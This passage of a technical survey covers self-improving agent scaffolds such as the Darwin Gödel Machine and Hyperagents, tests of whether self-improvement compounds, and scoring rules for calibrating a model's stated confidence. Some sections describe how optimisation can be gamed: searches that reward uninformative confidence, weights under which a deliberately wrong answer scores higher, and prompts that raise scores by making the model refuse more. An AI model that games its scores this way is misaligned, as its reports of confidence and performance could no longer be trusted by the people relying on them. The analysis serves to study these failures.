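In the simplest pattern, φ returns only the current version, and a new version replaces it if it passes the checks. Shah and Kathrotia's step-by-step search and *Self-Harness* both work this way. Each change is easy to review and undo, but an early decision can block later ones because the search never returns to a version it has rejected.

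Keeping an archive of branching versions avoids this but requires more evaluations. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, keep every working agent and choose the next parent at random. An agent's chance of being chosen rises with its score and falls with the number of working descendants it already has, so the search also tries less explored branches. The lineage of their best agent on one benchmark includes two versions, from rounds 4 and 56, that scored lower than their parents and would have been discarded by a search that accepted only improvements.

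In these two patterns, Π can stay the same. A third pattern makes Π editable too, so the search can change its own method.

### How much each system may rewrite

ADAS, introduced in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024), was the first of the well-known systems and the narrowest. It supplies a framework of under 100 lines and lets the optimiser model write one function, which receives a task and returns an answer. That function can call the task model any number of times and combine the replies in any way, but the improver and the framework stay fixed. The archive starts with hand-designed agents, and the optimiser model has to propose something new each time.

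Over 25 rounds, GPT-4 designed agents that used GPT-3.5 to solve small grid puzzles from the ARC benchmark. The third design had GPT-3.5 draft several solutions, refine them and combine the best. Later designs added feedback from simulated experts, and the best agent merged these ideas. In August 2024, Hu and colleagues reported that agents designed this way beat hand-designed ones by 13.6 points on DROP, a reading test, and by 14.4 points on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems.

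Meta-Harness, from March 2026, opens the whole task scaffold, including memory, retrieval and tools. The improver is still a fixed product, Claude Code. There is no rule for choosing a parent either, because the optimiser model can read every earlier version and decide for itself which to build on. Lee and colleagues report three sets of results:

- On three text-classification datasets with gpt-oss-120b as the task model, the discovered scaffold scored 48.6% on test data, compared with 40.9% for ACE, the playbook method.
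- On 200 olympiad-level mathematics problems, a scaffold that looks up similar solved problems raised the average of five models from 34.1% to 38.8%.
- On TerminalBench-2, the pass rate was 76.4% with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA, and 37.6% with Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 35.5% for the next best agent.

The TerminalBench-2 figures are the weakest evidence, because the search used the same 89 tasks as the final score. With Opus, the lead is also less than two tasks. In the classification experiment, every optimiser had the same number of evaluations, and GEPA did poorly at writing scaffold code. Its best candidate reached 40.2% on the search tasks, below the 44.2% from sampling independent rewrites of the starting scaffold.

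In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent that solves tasks also edits its own code. Each parent agent reads its own failure logs, proposes a feature and adds it to its code, so an agent that gets better at coding should also get better at improving itself. The procedure that turns logs into a proposal stays fixed, as do the methods for maintaining the archive and randomly selecting parents. In May 2025, Zhang and colleagues reported that 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the share of solved SWE-bench tasks from 20% to 50%. The edits included tools for viewing and replacing single lines, and a routine that makes several attempts and has a model pick the best.

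On Polyglot, a multi-language programming benchmark, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the edits and o3-mini solved the tasks. The score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, where most of the tasks were not used in the search.

*Hyperagents*, first published in March 2026, also lets the system edit the procedure that decides what to change. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the initial program consisted of one model call to solve a task and an improver with a command line, a file editor and an instruction to modify any part of the code. During the search, the improver gained a performance tracker and a memory of its own conclusions. In one entry, it recorded that version 55 judged papers accurately but too harshly and that version 64 was better balanced, and proposed combining the two. In the main experiments, the system could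 not edit the scoring or the choice of parent versions.

The extra freedom brought no advantage in programming. *Hyperagents* rose from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark, no better than the Darwin Gödel Machine with the same models and number of rounds. The benefits appeared in other fields. On test data for predicting whether a conference accepted a paper, the score rose from 0 to 0.710, compared with 0.630 for an existing hand-built reviewer. The starting score of 0 overstates the progress, because the first agent gave its verdicts in a format that the grader could not read. For designing the reward that trains a simulated four-legged robot, the score rose from 0.060 to 0.372.

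### Drawing each batch from five benchmarks

Most of these searches tune a scaffold to one kind of task, but *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) tunes one scaffold to five. Each round uses 12 new tasks from each of five benchmarks: command-line work, requests in simulated phone apps, questions about office documents, customer service at a bank, and software repair. The model attempts all 60 tasks, then uses the same scaffold to read the complete records of its attempts and edit the scaffold's code. After five rounds, Xu tests the resulting scaffold on separate tasks from each benchmark.

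The starting scaffold has 49 lines and consists of a short prompt, one tool for running commands, and a loop that ends when the model replies without using the tool. Xu limits the edits to 500 new lines in the first round and gradually lowers the limit to 100 in later rounds, because scaffolds in earlier trials without a limit had filled up with rules for individual tasks.

The mixed batch is meant to favour edits that help in several domains, but the procedure doesn't enforce this. A new version only has to run without crashing, and no program compares its score with the old version's. The safeguard is the model's judgement after seeing failures from all five benchmarks.

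The table shows average success on the held-out tasks, in per cent. The production scaffold is Claude Code for the GLM models and Codex for the GPT models. The evolved figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is the mean of three searches.

| Model | 49-line start | Production scaffold | Evolved scaffold | Change from start (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 53.8 | 58.9 | 59.0 | +5.3 (1.4 to 9.1) |
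| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.7 | 59.6 | 60.6 | +5.0 (1.5 to 8.6) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.2 | 54.3 | 55.1 | +1.9 (−2.0 to 6.0) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.5 | 54.8 | 37.2 | −9.2 (−13.8 to −4.8) |

With the two stronger models, the rewritten scaffolds performed as well as ones built by professional engineers, which is a good result for five rounds of unsupervised editing. With GPT-5.6 Sol, scores rose by 18 points on command-line work and 7 on software repair, and both improved in all three searches. Scores on the other three benchmarks rose in some searches and fell in others.

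GPT-5.6 Luna's decline came from one bad change that it repeatedly extended. In the first round, it added code that deletes old messages when the history gets long. The deleted messages sometimes included the user's request, so the agent repeated itself and its runs became longer. Luna treated the longer runs as pointless repetition and cut the history further, from 480,000 characters to 48,000 over the next three rounds. The share of runs that timed out rose from 6% at the start to 31% by the end. Comparing scores between versions would probably have caught this.

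Xu also tested GPT-5.6 Sol's scaffold on five benchmarks that the search had never used. The average score rose from 58.5 to 70.9, but almost all of the gain came from BrowseComp-Plus, where the agent searches a large collection of documents. The starting scaffold passed command output to the model at full length, and on 65 tasks this exceeded the model's input limit and ended the run. The evolved scaffold shortens long outputs and solved 57 of those 65 tasks. The average gain on the other four benchmarks was 1.6 points, small enough to be due to chance.

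Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues (2026) observe in *SIA* that scaffold edits mostly fix parsing, retries and the handling of tool calls, and rarely add expert reasoning that the model lacked. GPT-5.6 Sol fits this description, since nearly all its gains came from runs that had previously crashed or timed out. However, more than half of GLM-5.3's gain came from tasks that it had previously finished with a wrong answer.

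Hebbar and colleagues' own experiment also goes beyond repairs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote the scaffold that gpt-oss-120b used to sort Chinese criminal cases into 191 charges, and accuracy rose from 13.5% to 50.0%. The new scaffold trained a conventional text classifier on the labelled cases, which added knowledge the language model lacked. Retraining the model's weights then raised accuracy to 70.1%. The loop seems to have scored its attempts on the test cases throughout, so neither figure is a clean held-out result.

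### Whether the improvements compound

If an improver can write a better improver, the gains from each round could build on the last. Ren and colleagues trace this idea to programs such as EURISKO, which in the early 1980s rewrote its own problem-solving rules but relied on its user to weed out the bad ones. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove the change was beneficial. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a benchmark score instead of a proof to evaluate changes.

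A rising score does not show compounding by itself. A fixed improver that writes 80 versions will usually find a better one than an improver that writes 10, just as more draws from a hat give a higher maximum. The improver has to be measured separately from the agents it produces. *Hyperagents* introduces a suitable quantity, called improvement@*k*:

$$\mathrm{imp@}k(M) = S(A_k^*) - S(A_0)$$

Here *M* is an improver that stays frozen during the test, *A*₀ is the starting agent, *A*\**ₖ* is the best of up to *k* agents that *M* produces (chosen on validation tasks), and *S* is the score on test tasks. Suppose a search yields successive improvers *M*₀, *M*₁, *M*₂ and so on. Under plain repeated search, imp@*k* is the same for all of them. If the search found one useful trick, such as keeping notes, imp@*k* rises once and then levels off. Improvement compounds only if imp@*k* keeps rising, with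 each improver writing a better successor than the original could have with the same resources.

Zhang and colleagues froze improvers that had developed on paper review and robot rewards, then gave them 50 attempts at an unfamiliar task, grading olympiad mathematics solutions. The median gain was 0.630, compared with 0 for the original improver. Transferring only the improver gave 0.620, while transferring only the task-solving agent gave 0.100. The search had therefore produced a better improver, whose skills carried over to a different field. As with paper review, part of the difference from the original arose because the starting agent's output format made it score 0.

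A longer test gives less support for compounding. Zhang and colleagues ran the full system on the grading task for 200 rounds, with the improver editable. It reached 0.640 starting from the transferred agents and 0.610 starting from scratch, a difference that was not statistically significant. The experienced improver's large head start had almost disappeared, even though the comparison did not count the rounds it had already run on the other tasks. The frozen improvers had reached 0.630 after only 50 attempts, so the extra rounds and the freedom to edit the improver seem to have added very little. The task may have left little room for improvement, since a human-designed grader scored 0.670.

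Letting a system edit its own improver can help. When Zhang and colleagues froze the original improver of *Hyperagents*, the median score on paper review stayed at 0, compared with 0.710 for the full system. The Darwin Gödel Machine also did better than a version with a fixed improver, whose progress soon levelled off. But the fixed improvers in these tests were deliberately crude. When people adapted the Darwin Gödel Machine's fixed procedure to each task by hand, the system scored 0.590 on paper review and 0.348 on robot rewards, and *Hyperagents* did not beat it by a statistically significant margin. So far, self-editing has done roughly as well as having an engineer set up the improver properly at the start.

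*HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) gives another reason to expect modest returns. It compares how well language models optimise scaffolds and finds that newer models are generally better, but that running them in their makers' own coding tools gives no consistent advantage. If the improver's scaffold makes little difference once it is reasonably good, rewriting it repeatedly will not add much, and most progress will come from better models. Xu's results also suggest this, since the four models started with identical scaffolds and ended 23 points apart. Every edit in Xu's method also changes the improver, but the experiment had no fixed improver for comparison, so it cannot separate the effect of changing the improver from the edit's direct effect on task performance.

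A convincing test of whether self-improvement compounds would compare versions of the improver saved at several stages of a long search, giving each the same starting agent, unfamiliar tasks and number of attempts. The original improver would also get as much computation as the whole search had used, and the tasks would need to leave plenty of room for scores to rise. None of these systems has been tested this way. STOP came close to measuring a series of improvers, with one to three rounds of self-editing, but three rounds are too few to distinguish compounding from a single useful trick.

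## How calibration is scored and used to choose between prompts

The searches described so far chose candidates mainly by how many tasks they solved, and most ignored how confident the task model was in its answers. To make that confidence more reliable, a search has to score it. The choice of score matters because expected calibration error, one of the most widely used, can favour a prompt whose confidence contains no information about which answers are right.

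### Three scores for stated confidence

Suppose the task model answers *n* questions and attaches a probability *pᵢ* to each answer. Let *yᵢ* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the two:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. A model that guesses at random on four-choice questions and states 25% confidence each time scores 0.1875 on average. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses this figure as its baseline.

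The *logarithmic score* punishes confident mistakes more severely:

$$\mathrm{Log} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\,y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\,\big]$$

The log score has no upper limit, and a single wrong answer with a confidence of 100% makes it infinite. GPT-4o-mini, whose stated confidence was 100% on every ticket in Gupta's experiment, would have an infinite log score but a Brier score of 0.541.

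*Expected calibration error*, or ECE, compares groups of answers instead of single ones. A program sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width. For each bin *b*, it takes the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and weights the gap by the number of answers *n_b* in the bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\bar p_b - \bar y_b\big|$$

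An ECE of 0 means that, in every bin, the model was right as often as it said it would be.

### Two prompts with the same accuracy

Two prompts might each lead the model to answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. Under prompt A, it gives 70% confidence on every question. Under prompt B, it gives 90% confidence on 50 questions and gets 45 of them right, and it gives 60% on the other 50 and gets 25 right.

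| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.05 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.175 |
| Log score | 0.611 | 0.519 |

Prompt B's ECE comes from the second group, where the model states 60% confidence but is right half the time, a gap of 0.10 on half the questions. A search that minimises ECE would therefore keep prompt A, even though its confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Minimising the Brier score or the log score would instead select prompt B.

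The help desk would want prompt B too. Gupta's costs are 1 for a human decision and 5 for a wrong routing, so a ticket must reach 80% to be automated. With prompt A, no ticket does, so people sort all of them at a cost of 1 per ticket. With prompt B, the help desk can automate the 50 tickets at 90%. Five of these go wrong, which costs 25, and sorting the other 50 by hand costs 50, for an average of 0.75 per ticket.

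### Why honesty pays under one score and not the other

Suppose an answer has a true chance *q* of being right and the model states *p*. The expected Brier score is

$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}\big[(p-y)^2\big] &= q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2\\ &= (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)\end{aligned}$$

The term *q*(1 − *q*) does not depend on what the model states, and (*p* − *q*)² is smallest when *p* = *q*. The expected score is therefore lowest when the model states its true belief. Statisticians call a score with this property a *proper scoring rule*. The log score is proper too.

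A forecaster can lower its expected calibration error (ECE) by reporting something other than the true probabilities, even when it knows them. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, give an example in which the true probabilities are spread evenly between one third and two thirds. A forecaster who knows each probability and reports it exactly will almost never repeat a number. Without binning, each forecast forms its own group with a single outcome, either 0 or 1, so the gap between forecast and outcome is always at least one third. A forecaster who says 50% every time has one large group, and the gap between 50% and the group's average outcome shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. Hartline and colleagues also prove that replacing all of a forecaster's probabilities with their average never raises the ECE, whatever the outcomes.

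Sorting forecasts into bins reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* that, with *m* bins and *n* forecasts, an honest forecaster gets an error of about √(*m*/*n*) by chance, compared with 1/√*n* for someone who always states the same number. With ten bins, the honest forecaster's error is roughly three times as large. The number of bins can also change which candidate scores best. When Lu and colleagues compared versions of an image classifier using 5 bins and then 2,000, the relationship between calibration error and predictive quality reversed.

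Prompt B's entire ECE could be noise from the same effect. If its 60% answers really had a 60% chance of being right, there would still be about a one in ten chance that 25 or fewer of the 50 were right.

*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) introduced the requirement that a calibration measure should not reward misreporting, and Hartline and colleagues designed one that meets it exactly. Their measure splits the forecasts in two at a random confidence level, squares the total discrepancy on each side and averages over all possible splits. Prompt A would still score better, with 0 compared with 0.0025 for prompt B. A pure calibration measure cannot show which prompt is better, because it does not measure how well the forecasts separate right answers from wrong ones.

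### What a Brier score is made of

The Brier score combines calibration with discrimination, and a formula published by Murphy in 1973 separates them. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, a benchmark for AI forecasters, write it as

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(\bar p_b-\bar y_b)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(\bar y_b-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}}$$

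where *ȳ* is the overall share of right answers. The formula is exact when all answers in a bin have the same stated confidence. Reliability measures miscalibration, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution measures how far the success rates of the bins differ from the average. It is high when the model's confidence sorts easy questions from hard ones.

| | Uncertainty | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
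|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Prompt B | 0.21 | 0.005 | 0.04 | 0.175 |

Prompt B loses 0.005 through its overconfidence at 60% and gains 0.04 from knowing which half of the questions is easier.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov describe the uncertainty term as a property of the questions that the forecaster cannot influence. This is true for forecasts of events in the world, but when a model rates its own answers, *ȳ* is its accuracy, which a new prompt can change. Suppose a prompt raises accuracy from 70% to 90%, and the model gives its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question, both before and after the change. The Brier score falls from 0.21 to 0.09, although the confidence still does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If the model instead always claims certainty, the Brier score and the ECE both equal the error rate, so any gain in accuracy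 looks like better calibration.

Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested eleven open models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. The larger models had lower ECE because their accuracy was closer to their stated confidence, which hardly changed with size. The median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model on both sets of questions.

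Below 50% accuracy, the uncertainty term of the Brier score rises as accuracy improves. A model that always states its true average success rate has a Brier score of 0.21 at 30% accuracy and 0.25, a worse score, at 50%. Anyone comparing two prompts therefore needs to see accuracy, reliability and resolution separately.

### Where calibration can enter the loop

An optimiser model can correct overconfidence more directly if the feedback it receives mentions the problem. Fatahi Bayat, Aminnaseri and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling*, built a prompt optimiser, RPT, that provides this feedback. After each run, a program computes the average confidence and the Brier score. A second language model reviews each wrong answer and comments on whether its confidence was appropriate. The optimiser model receives a summary, with instructions to improve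 accuracy first and calibration second. The second model does not review right answers with needlessly low confidence, so its comments push mostly towards less confidence.

The prompt that RPT produced for the HotpotQA question-answering test contains a table of confidence levels. The task model should state 0.85 if exactly one unambiguous passage supports the answer, about 0.55 if there is minor ambiguity, about 0.35 if the support is partial, and at most 0.25 if it is tenuous. Such a table could improve resolution because it ties confidence to the evidence for each answer. But the levels are the optimiser model's guesses, so they may be miscalibrated. For example, 0.85 is too low if answers supported by one unambiguous passage are right 95% of the time.

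Feedback influences which prompts the optimiser model writes, but a separate rule determines which ones are kept. For comparison, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also ran a version of GEPA that gave the optimiser model the confidence data but still selected prompts mainly on task performance. Under such a rule, a revision that improves calibration but leaves accuracy unchanged has little chance of replacing the prompt it was based on.

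RPT therefore counts calibration in the final choice as well. A simple rule of this kind keeps the candidate *c* with the highest value of

$$J(c) = \mathrm{Accuracy}(c) - \lambda \cdot \mathrm{Brier}(c)$$

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues give a negative Brier term as an example but do not state the weight λ they used. The weight sets how much accuracy the search will trade for a better Brier score. Suppose prompt C gets 74 of 100 questions right but leads the model to claim certainty on all of them, for a Brier score of 0.26. Prompt B gets 70 right and has a Brier score of 0.175, where lower is better. The two prompts tie at λ = 0.04/0.085, or about 0.47. The search selects C below that weight and B above it. At λ = 0, it selects by accuracy alone.

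If the weight λ is too large, a deliberately wrong answer can score higher than an honest attempt. When an answer has a chance *q* of being right and the model states *q* honestly, its expected contribution to *J* is *q* − λ*q*(1 − *q*). At λ = 1 this equals *q*², which rises with *q*, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. The same is true for smaller weights. At λ = 2, an honest answer with a 40% chance of being right contributes −0.08, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% contributes 0. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) prove the λ = 1 result in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, for a reward used in retraining. On HotpotQA, a model they trained with that reward reached 62.1% accuracy, close to the 63.0% of a model trained on correctness alone.

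The log score is riskier in this role because, at λ = 1, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being correct contributes −0.19, while a deliberately wrong one again contributes 0. Lu and colleagues trace the problem to the model choosing the answer whose correctness it then predicts, which lets it improve its calibration by changing the answer.

Someone who doesn't want to fix the weight between accuracy and calibration in advance can use a Pareto set. GEPA's Pareto set compares prompts question by question, but this one compares them on accuracy and a score for confidence. The search drops a prompt only if another is at least as good on both measures and better on one, and the user picks from those that remain. *COM-BOM* (Luo and Deshwal, 2025) uses accuracy and ECE to choose which of 32 solved examples to put in a prompt. It plots each set of examples it tries as a point, then estimates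 which untried set would most enlarge the area that the best points cover. On a set of health questions, searching for accuracy alone tended to harm calibration, and searching for low ECE alone harmed accuracy.

Using ECE as an axis brings back the earlier problem. Prompts A and B have equal accuracy and A has the lower ECE, so A would dominate B and the search would drop B. With the Brier score instead, B would dominate A. The set also needs enough candidates to be informative. *MAGE* (2026), a prompt optimiser that uses accuracy and prompt length among its axes, found that three candidates per round were too similar in accuracy for Pareto selection to have much effect, while five were enough.

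Any scoring rule used in a search has to cover questions that the model refuses to answer or answers without a usable confidence. *ConfidenceBench* counts these as a random guess with 25% confidence. Leaving them out would inflate the scores of models that refuse the hardest questions, and an optimiser could then raise the score by writing a prompt that makes the model refuse more often.

### What stated confidence can reveal

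Most of these methods use *verbalised confidence*, a probability that the model writes next to its answer. Collecting it takes almost no extra computation and works through any text interface. COM-BOM instead runs each question several times and uses the share of replies that agree as the confidence, which takes many more model calls.

The written number contains some information. A common measure of discrimination, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5. Prompt A scores 0.5 and prompt B scores 0.74. In Shen's tests, the models scored between 0.47 and 0.66. Gemma 3 12B got 89.2% of a set of school science questions right, but its AUROC was only 0.509, so its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

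Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, measured an average AUROC of 0.66 for verbalised confidence across eleven models on PopQA, a set of factual questions. The probabilities that the same models assigned to the words of their answers reached 0.84. These word probabilities evidently contained information about the models' reliability that their verbalised confidence did not, but many commercial interfaces hide them.

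Xia and colleagues also sampled ten answers to each question and compared the confidence that models stated for answers with different meanings. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference beyond the variation among paraphrases of the same answer was only about 0.03 on one set of questions and 0.07 on PopQA. Verbalised confidence seems to reflect how hard the question looks more than how good the answer is. The usual scores can fail to reveal this. In a simulation, an estimator based only on the difficulty of each question achieved an ECE of 0.01, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83. Its estimates would help in deciding which questions to send to a person, but not in choosing among several answers to the same question.

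Studies seem to disagree about how much wording matters, probably because small paraphrases of the task have little effect on stated confidence, while changes to the way a prompt asks for confidence have a large one. Xia and colleagues found that verbalised confidence varied by only 0.01 to 0.02 across ten phrasings of the instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". But *Scaling with Confidence* (2026) describes confidence prompts as heavily dependent on their wording, and *DirEAG* (2026) reports from earlier studies that the stated number can change depending on whether the prompt asks for it directly, asks for several possible answers or asks for reasoning first. The scale is also a choice, although *Rescaling confidence* (2026) points out that most research takes a scale from 0 to 100 for granted.

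Prompt optimisers can change all of these things, so they can shift a model's stated confidence considerably without making it any better at distinguishing the model's correct answers from its wrong ones.

### Recalibration after the fact

Developers can adjust stated confidence with much less effort by fitting a simple curve that maps it to the actual success rate on a few hundred answers whose correctness is known. They then apply the curve to every later answer, leaving the prompt and the model unchanged.

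The standard curves work with log-odds, logit(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and turn the result back into a probability with the function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ). *Temperature scaling* divides the log-odds by a constant *T*, and *Platt scaling* multiplies them by a slope *a* and adds an offset *b*:

$$p_{\text{temp}} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{logit}(p)}{T}\right), \qquad p_{\text{Platt}} = \sigma\big(a\cdot\mathrm{logit}(p) + b\big)$$

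With *T* = 2, for example, a stated 90% becomes 75%. Temperature scaling cannot move a probability across 50%, because dividing the log-odds by a positive number does not change their sign. If a model always states more than 50% and is right less than half the time, no temperature can calibrate it, but Platt scaling can because it also adds an offset to the log-odds.

Shen fitted both curves on 200 questions for each of the 22 combinations of model and question set, then tested them on other questions from the same set. Platt scaling lowered the ECE in 21 of the 22. The table gives five of the combinations. ARC contains school science questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions.

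| Model and questions | Accuracy | ECE as stated | After temperature scaling | After Platt scaling | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, TruthfulQA | 22.4% | 0.631 | 0.283 | 0.060 | 0.477 |
| Gemma 3 1B, ARC | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.262 | 0.030 | 0.516 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TruthfulQA | 69.2% | 0.211 | 0.080 | 0.030 | 0.581 |
| Gemma 3 12B, ARC | 89.2% | 0.068 | 0.050 | 0.051 | 0.509 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, ARC | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.655 |

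AUROC has a single column because neither method changes it. Adjusting confidence scores with a curve that always rises, as all of Shen's fitted Platt curves did, keeps the answers in the same order of confidence. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reports similarly large corrections. On PopQA, Platt scaling lowered the ECE of Llama 3.2 3B from 0.568 to 0.008, while temperature scaling lowered it only to 0.302.

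Confidence can have low ECE after recalibration and still not be useful. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) found that Platt scaling often cut calibration error from above 0.400 to below 0.030, but tended to squeeze the probabilities into a narrow range around the average success rate. This makes the model something like prompt A. The narrow range is a fair description of a model whose confidence contained little information to begin with. Shen also looked for a confidence level above which each model could answer unaided, with a statistical guarantee of at most 20% errors, and found one for only three of the 22 combinations.

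In terms of Murphy's formula, recalibration improves reliability but can't add resolution. It can't help prompt A, which gives only one confidence value. For prompt B, a Platt curve with a slope of 1.23 and an offset of −0.50 leaves 90% unchanged and lowers 60% to 50%. This reduces the ECE to zero and the Brier score to 0.170, if the success rates stay the same on new questions.

Any claim that a prompt optimiser improves calibration should be tested by fitting separate Platt curves to the starting and optimised prompts on the same labelled questions, then comparing accuracy and Brier scores on held-out questions. If the optimised prompt's advantage in Brier score disappears, the search improved confidence no more than fitting the curve's two parameters could have. If an advantage remains at similar accuracy, the new prompt has probably made the model better at recognising its own mistakes.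 Fatahi Bayat and colleagues compared RPT with the confidence-aware version of GEPA, but not with a recalibrated starting prompt.

Recalibration needs labelled answers from the target task, because a curve fitted on one task can be badly wrong on another. For Qwen2.5 7B, the best temperature was 0.97 on ARC and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. A new prompt can also change how the model states its confidence, so each accepted revision needs a new fit.

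## Whether optimised prompts make stated confidence more accurate

Few studies have explicitly optimised prompts for calibration. The most direct test so far is Reflective Prompt Tuning (RPT), which Fatahi Bayat and colleagues published in May 2026. Its prompts lowered the Brier score in all twelve experiments, but higher accuracy alone would explain more than half of the fall in every experiment, and all of it in five.

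### How RPT diagnoses a prompt

GEPA revises a prompt after seeing a handful of tasks, which may not be typical. RPT runs each prompt on its whole optimisation set, between 123 and 500 questions depending on the task, and looks for failures that recur. Each round has four steps:

1. The optimiser model calls a diagnostic function, which runs the task model on every question and scores its answers and its stated confidence.
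2. A critic model writes up to three diagnoses for each wrong answer. In a question that needs facts from two articles, for example, the task model may have followed the wrong intermediate person or place.
3. GPT-4.1 groups similar diagnoses into 10 clusters, or 20 for the largest task. The diagnostic report describes each cluster that holds more than 10% of the diagnoses and gives examples, so rarer failures drop out.
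4. The optimiser model reads this report together with all earlier ones, then writes a new prompt or stops.

The earlier reports show the optimiser model which failures have persisted through several revisions and which edits did not help, so it is less likely to try the same fix twice.

At the end of the run, a program scores every prompt on a separate development set and keeps the one with the best combination of task score and calibration. The last prompt is often not the best. Prompts tended to get longer from round to round, while development-set scores rose early and then levelled off or fluctuated.

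### Task scores against GEPA, MIPROv2 and ACE

GPT-4.1 was the task model in every run, and each of four other models was used in turn as the optimiser. The three tasks were HotpotQA (500 test questions), LiveBench-Math (122) and Formula (200), a set of calculations on company accounts. The table shows the average score over the three tasks, in per cent.

| Method | Starting prompt | GPT-5 as optimiser | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
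|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPT | 62.0 | 74.3 | 68.5 | 70.1 | 67.7 |
| ACE | 60.2 | 71.2 | 71.6 | 70.4 | 68.7 |
| MIPROv2 | 54.3 | 63.6 | 62.3 | 61.3 | 60.0 |
| GEPA | 53.2 | 61.5 | 61.3 | 62.9 | 61.9 |

RPT came first with GPT-5, and ACE came first with the other three models. Both led GEPA and MIPROv2 by a wide margin, partly because they started from better prompts. On LiveBench-Math, RPT's starting prompt scored 58.1% and GEPA's scored 40.6%. With GPT-5, the average gains over each method's own starting prompt were 12.3 points for RPT, 11.0 for ACE, 9.3 for MIPROv2 and 8.3 for GEPA. The methods' budgets were not matched either, and Fatahi Bayat and colleagues acknowledge that RPT costs more than optimisers that work from small batches.

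RPT also depends heavily on its optimiser model. On Formula, it reached 84.0% with GPT-5 but at most 74.0% with the other three, whereas ACE reached at least 83.0% with all four.

### How much of the Brier gain is accuracy

The calibration test compared the method with the confidence-aware version of GEPA. Both lowered the Brier score in most cases. A simple check shows how much of the reduction came from better answers.

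If a model always states 100% confidence, its Brier score equals its error rate, so each percentage point of accuracy it gains lowers the score by 0.01. GPT-4.1 started close to this extreme. With RPT's starting prompt, it answered 55.5% of the HotpotQA questions correctly and had a Brier score of 0.438, almost the same as if it had stated 99% confidence in every answer. Stating 100% would have given 0.445.

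In the table, "left over" is the fall in the Brier score minus the rise in the task score. A negative figure means the Brier score improved less than expected from the better answers alone.

| Task and optimiser model | RPT: task score | RPT: Brier | Left over | GEPA: task score | GEPA: Brier | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, GPT-5 | 55.5 → 68.4 | 0.438 → 0.241 | 0.068 | 57.6 → 66.8 | 0.410 → 0.296 | 0.022 |
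| HotpotQA, GPT-5-mini | 55.5 → 65.2 | 0.438 → 0.309 | 0.032 | 57.6 → 65.6 | 0.410 → 0.309 | 0.021 |
| HotpotQA, Gemini Pro | 55.5 → 65.8 | 0.438 → 0.326 | 0.009 | 57.6 → 68.0 | 0.410 → 0.306 | 0.000 |
| HotpotQA, Flash-Lite | 55.5 → 64.6 | 0.438 → 0.346 | 0.001 | 57.6 → 66.4 | 0.410 → 0.325 | −0.003 |
| LiveBench-Math, GPT-5 | 58.1 → 70.5 | 0.347 → 0.174 | 0.049 | 40.1 → 42.2 | 0.543 → 0.519 | 0.003 |
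| LiveBench-Math, GPT-5-mini | 58.1 → 65.6 | 0.347 → 0.287 | −0.015 | 40.1 → 40.1 | 0.543 → 0.543 | 0.000 |
| LiveBench-Math, Gemini Pro | 58.1 → 70.4 | 0.347 → 0.244 | −0.020 | 40.1 → 46.9 | 0.543 → 0.475 | 0.000 |
| LiveBench-Math, Flash-Lite | 58.1 → 64.9 | 0.347 → 0.311 | −0.032 | 40.1 → 45.6 | 0.543 → 0.484 | 0.004 |
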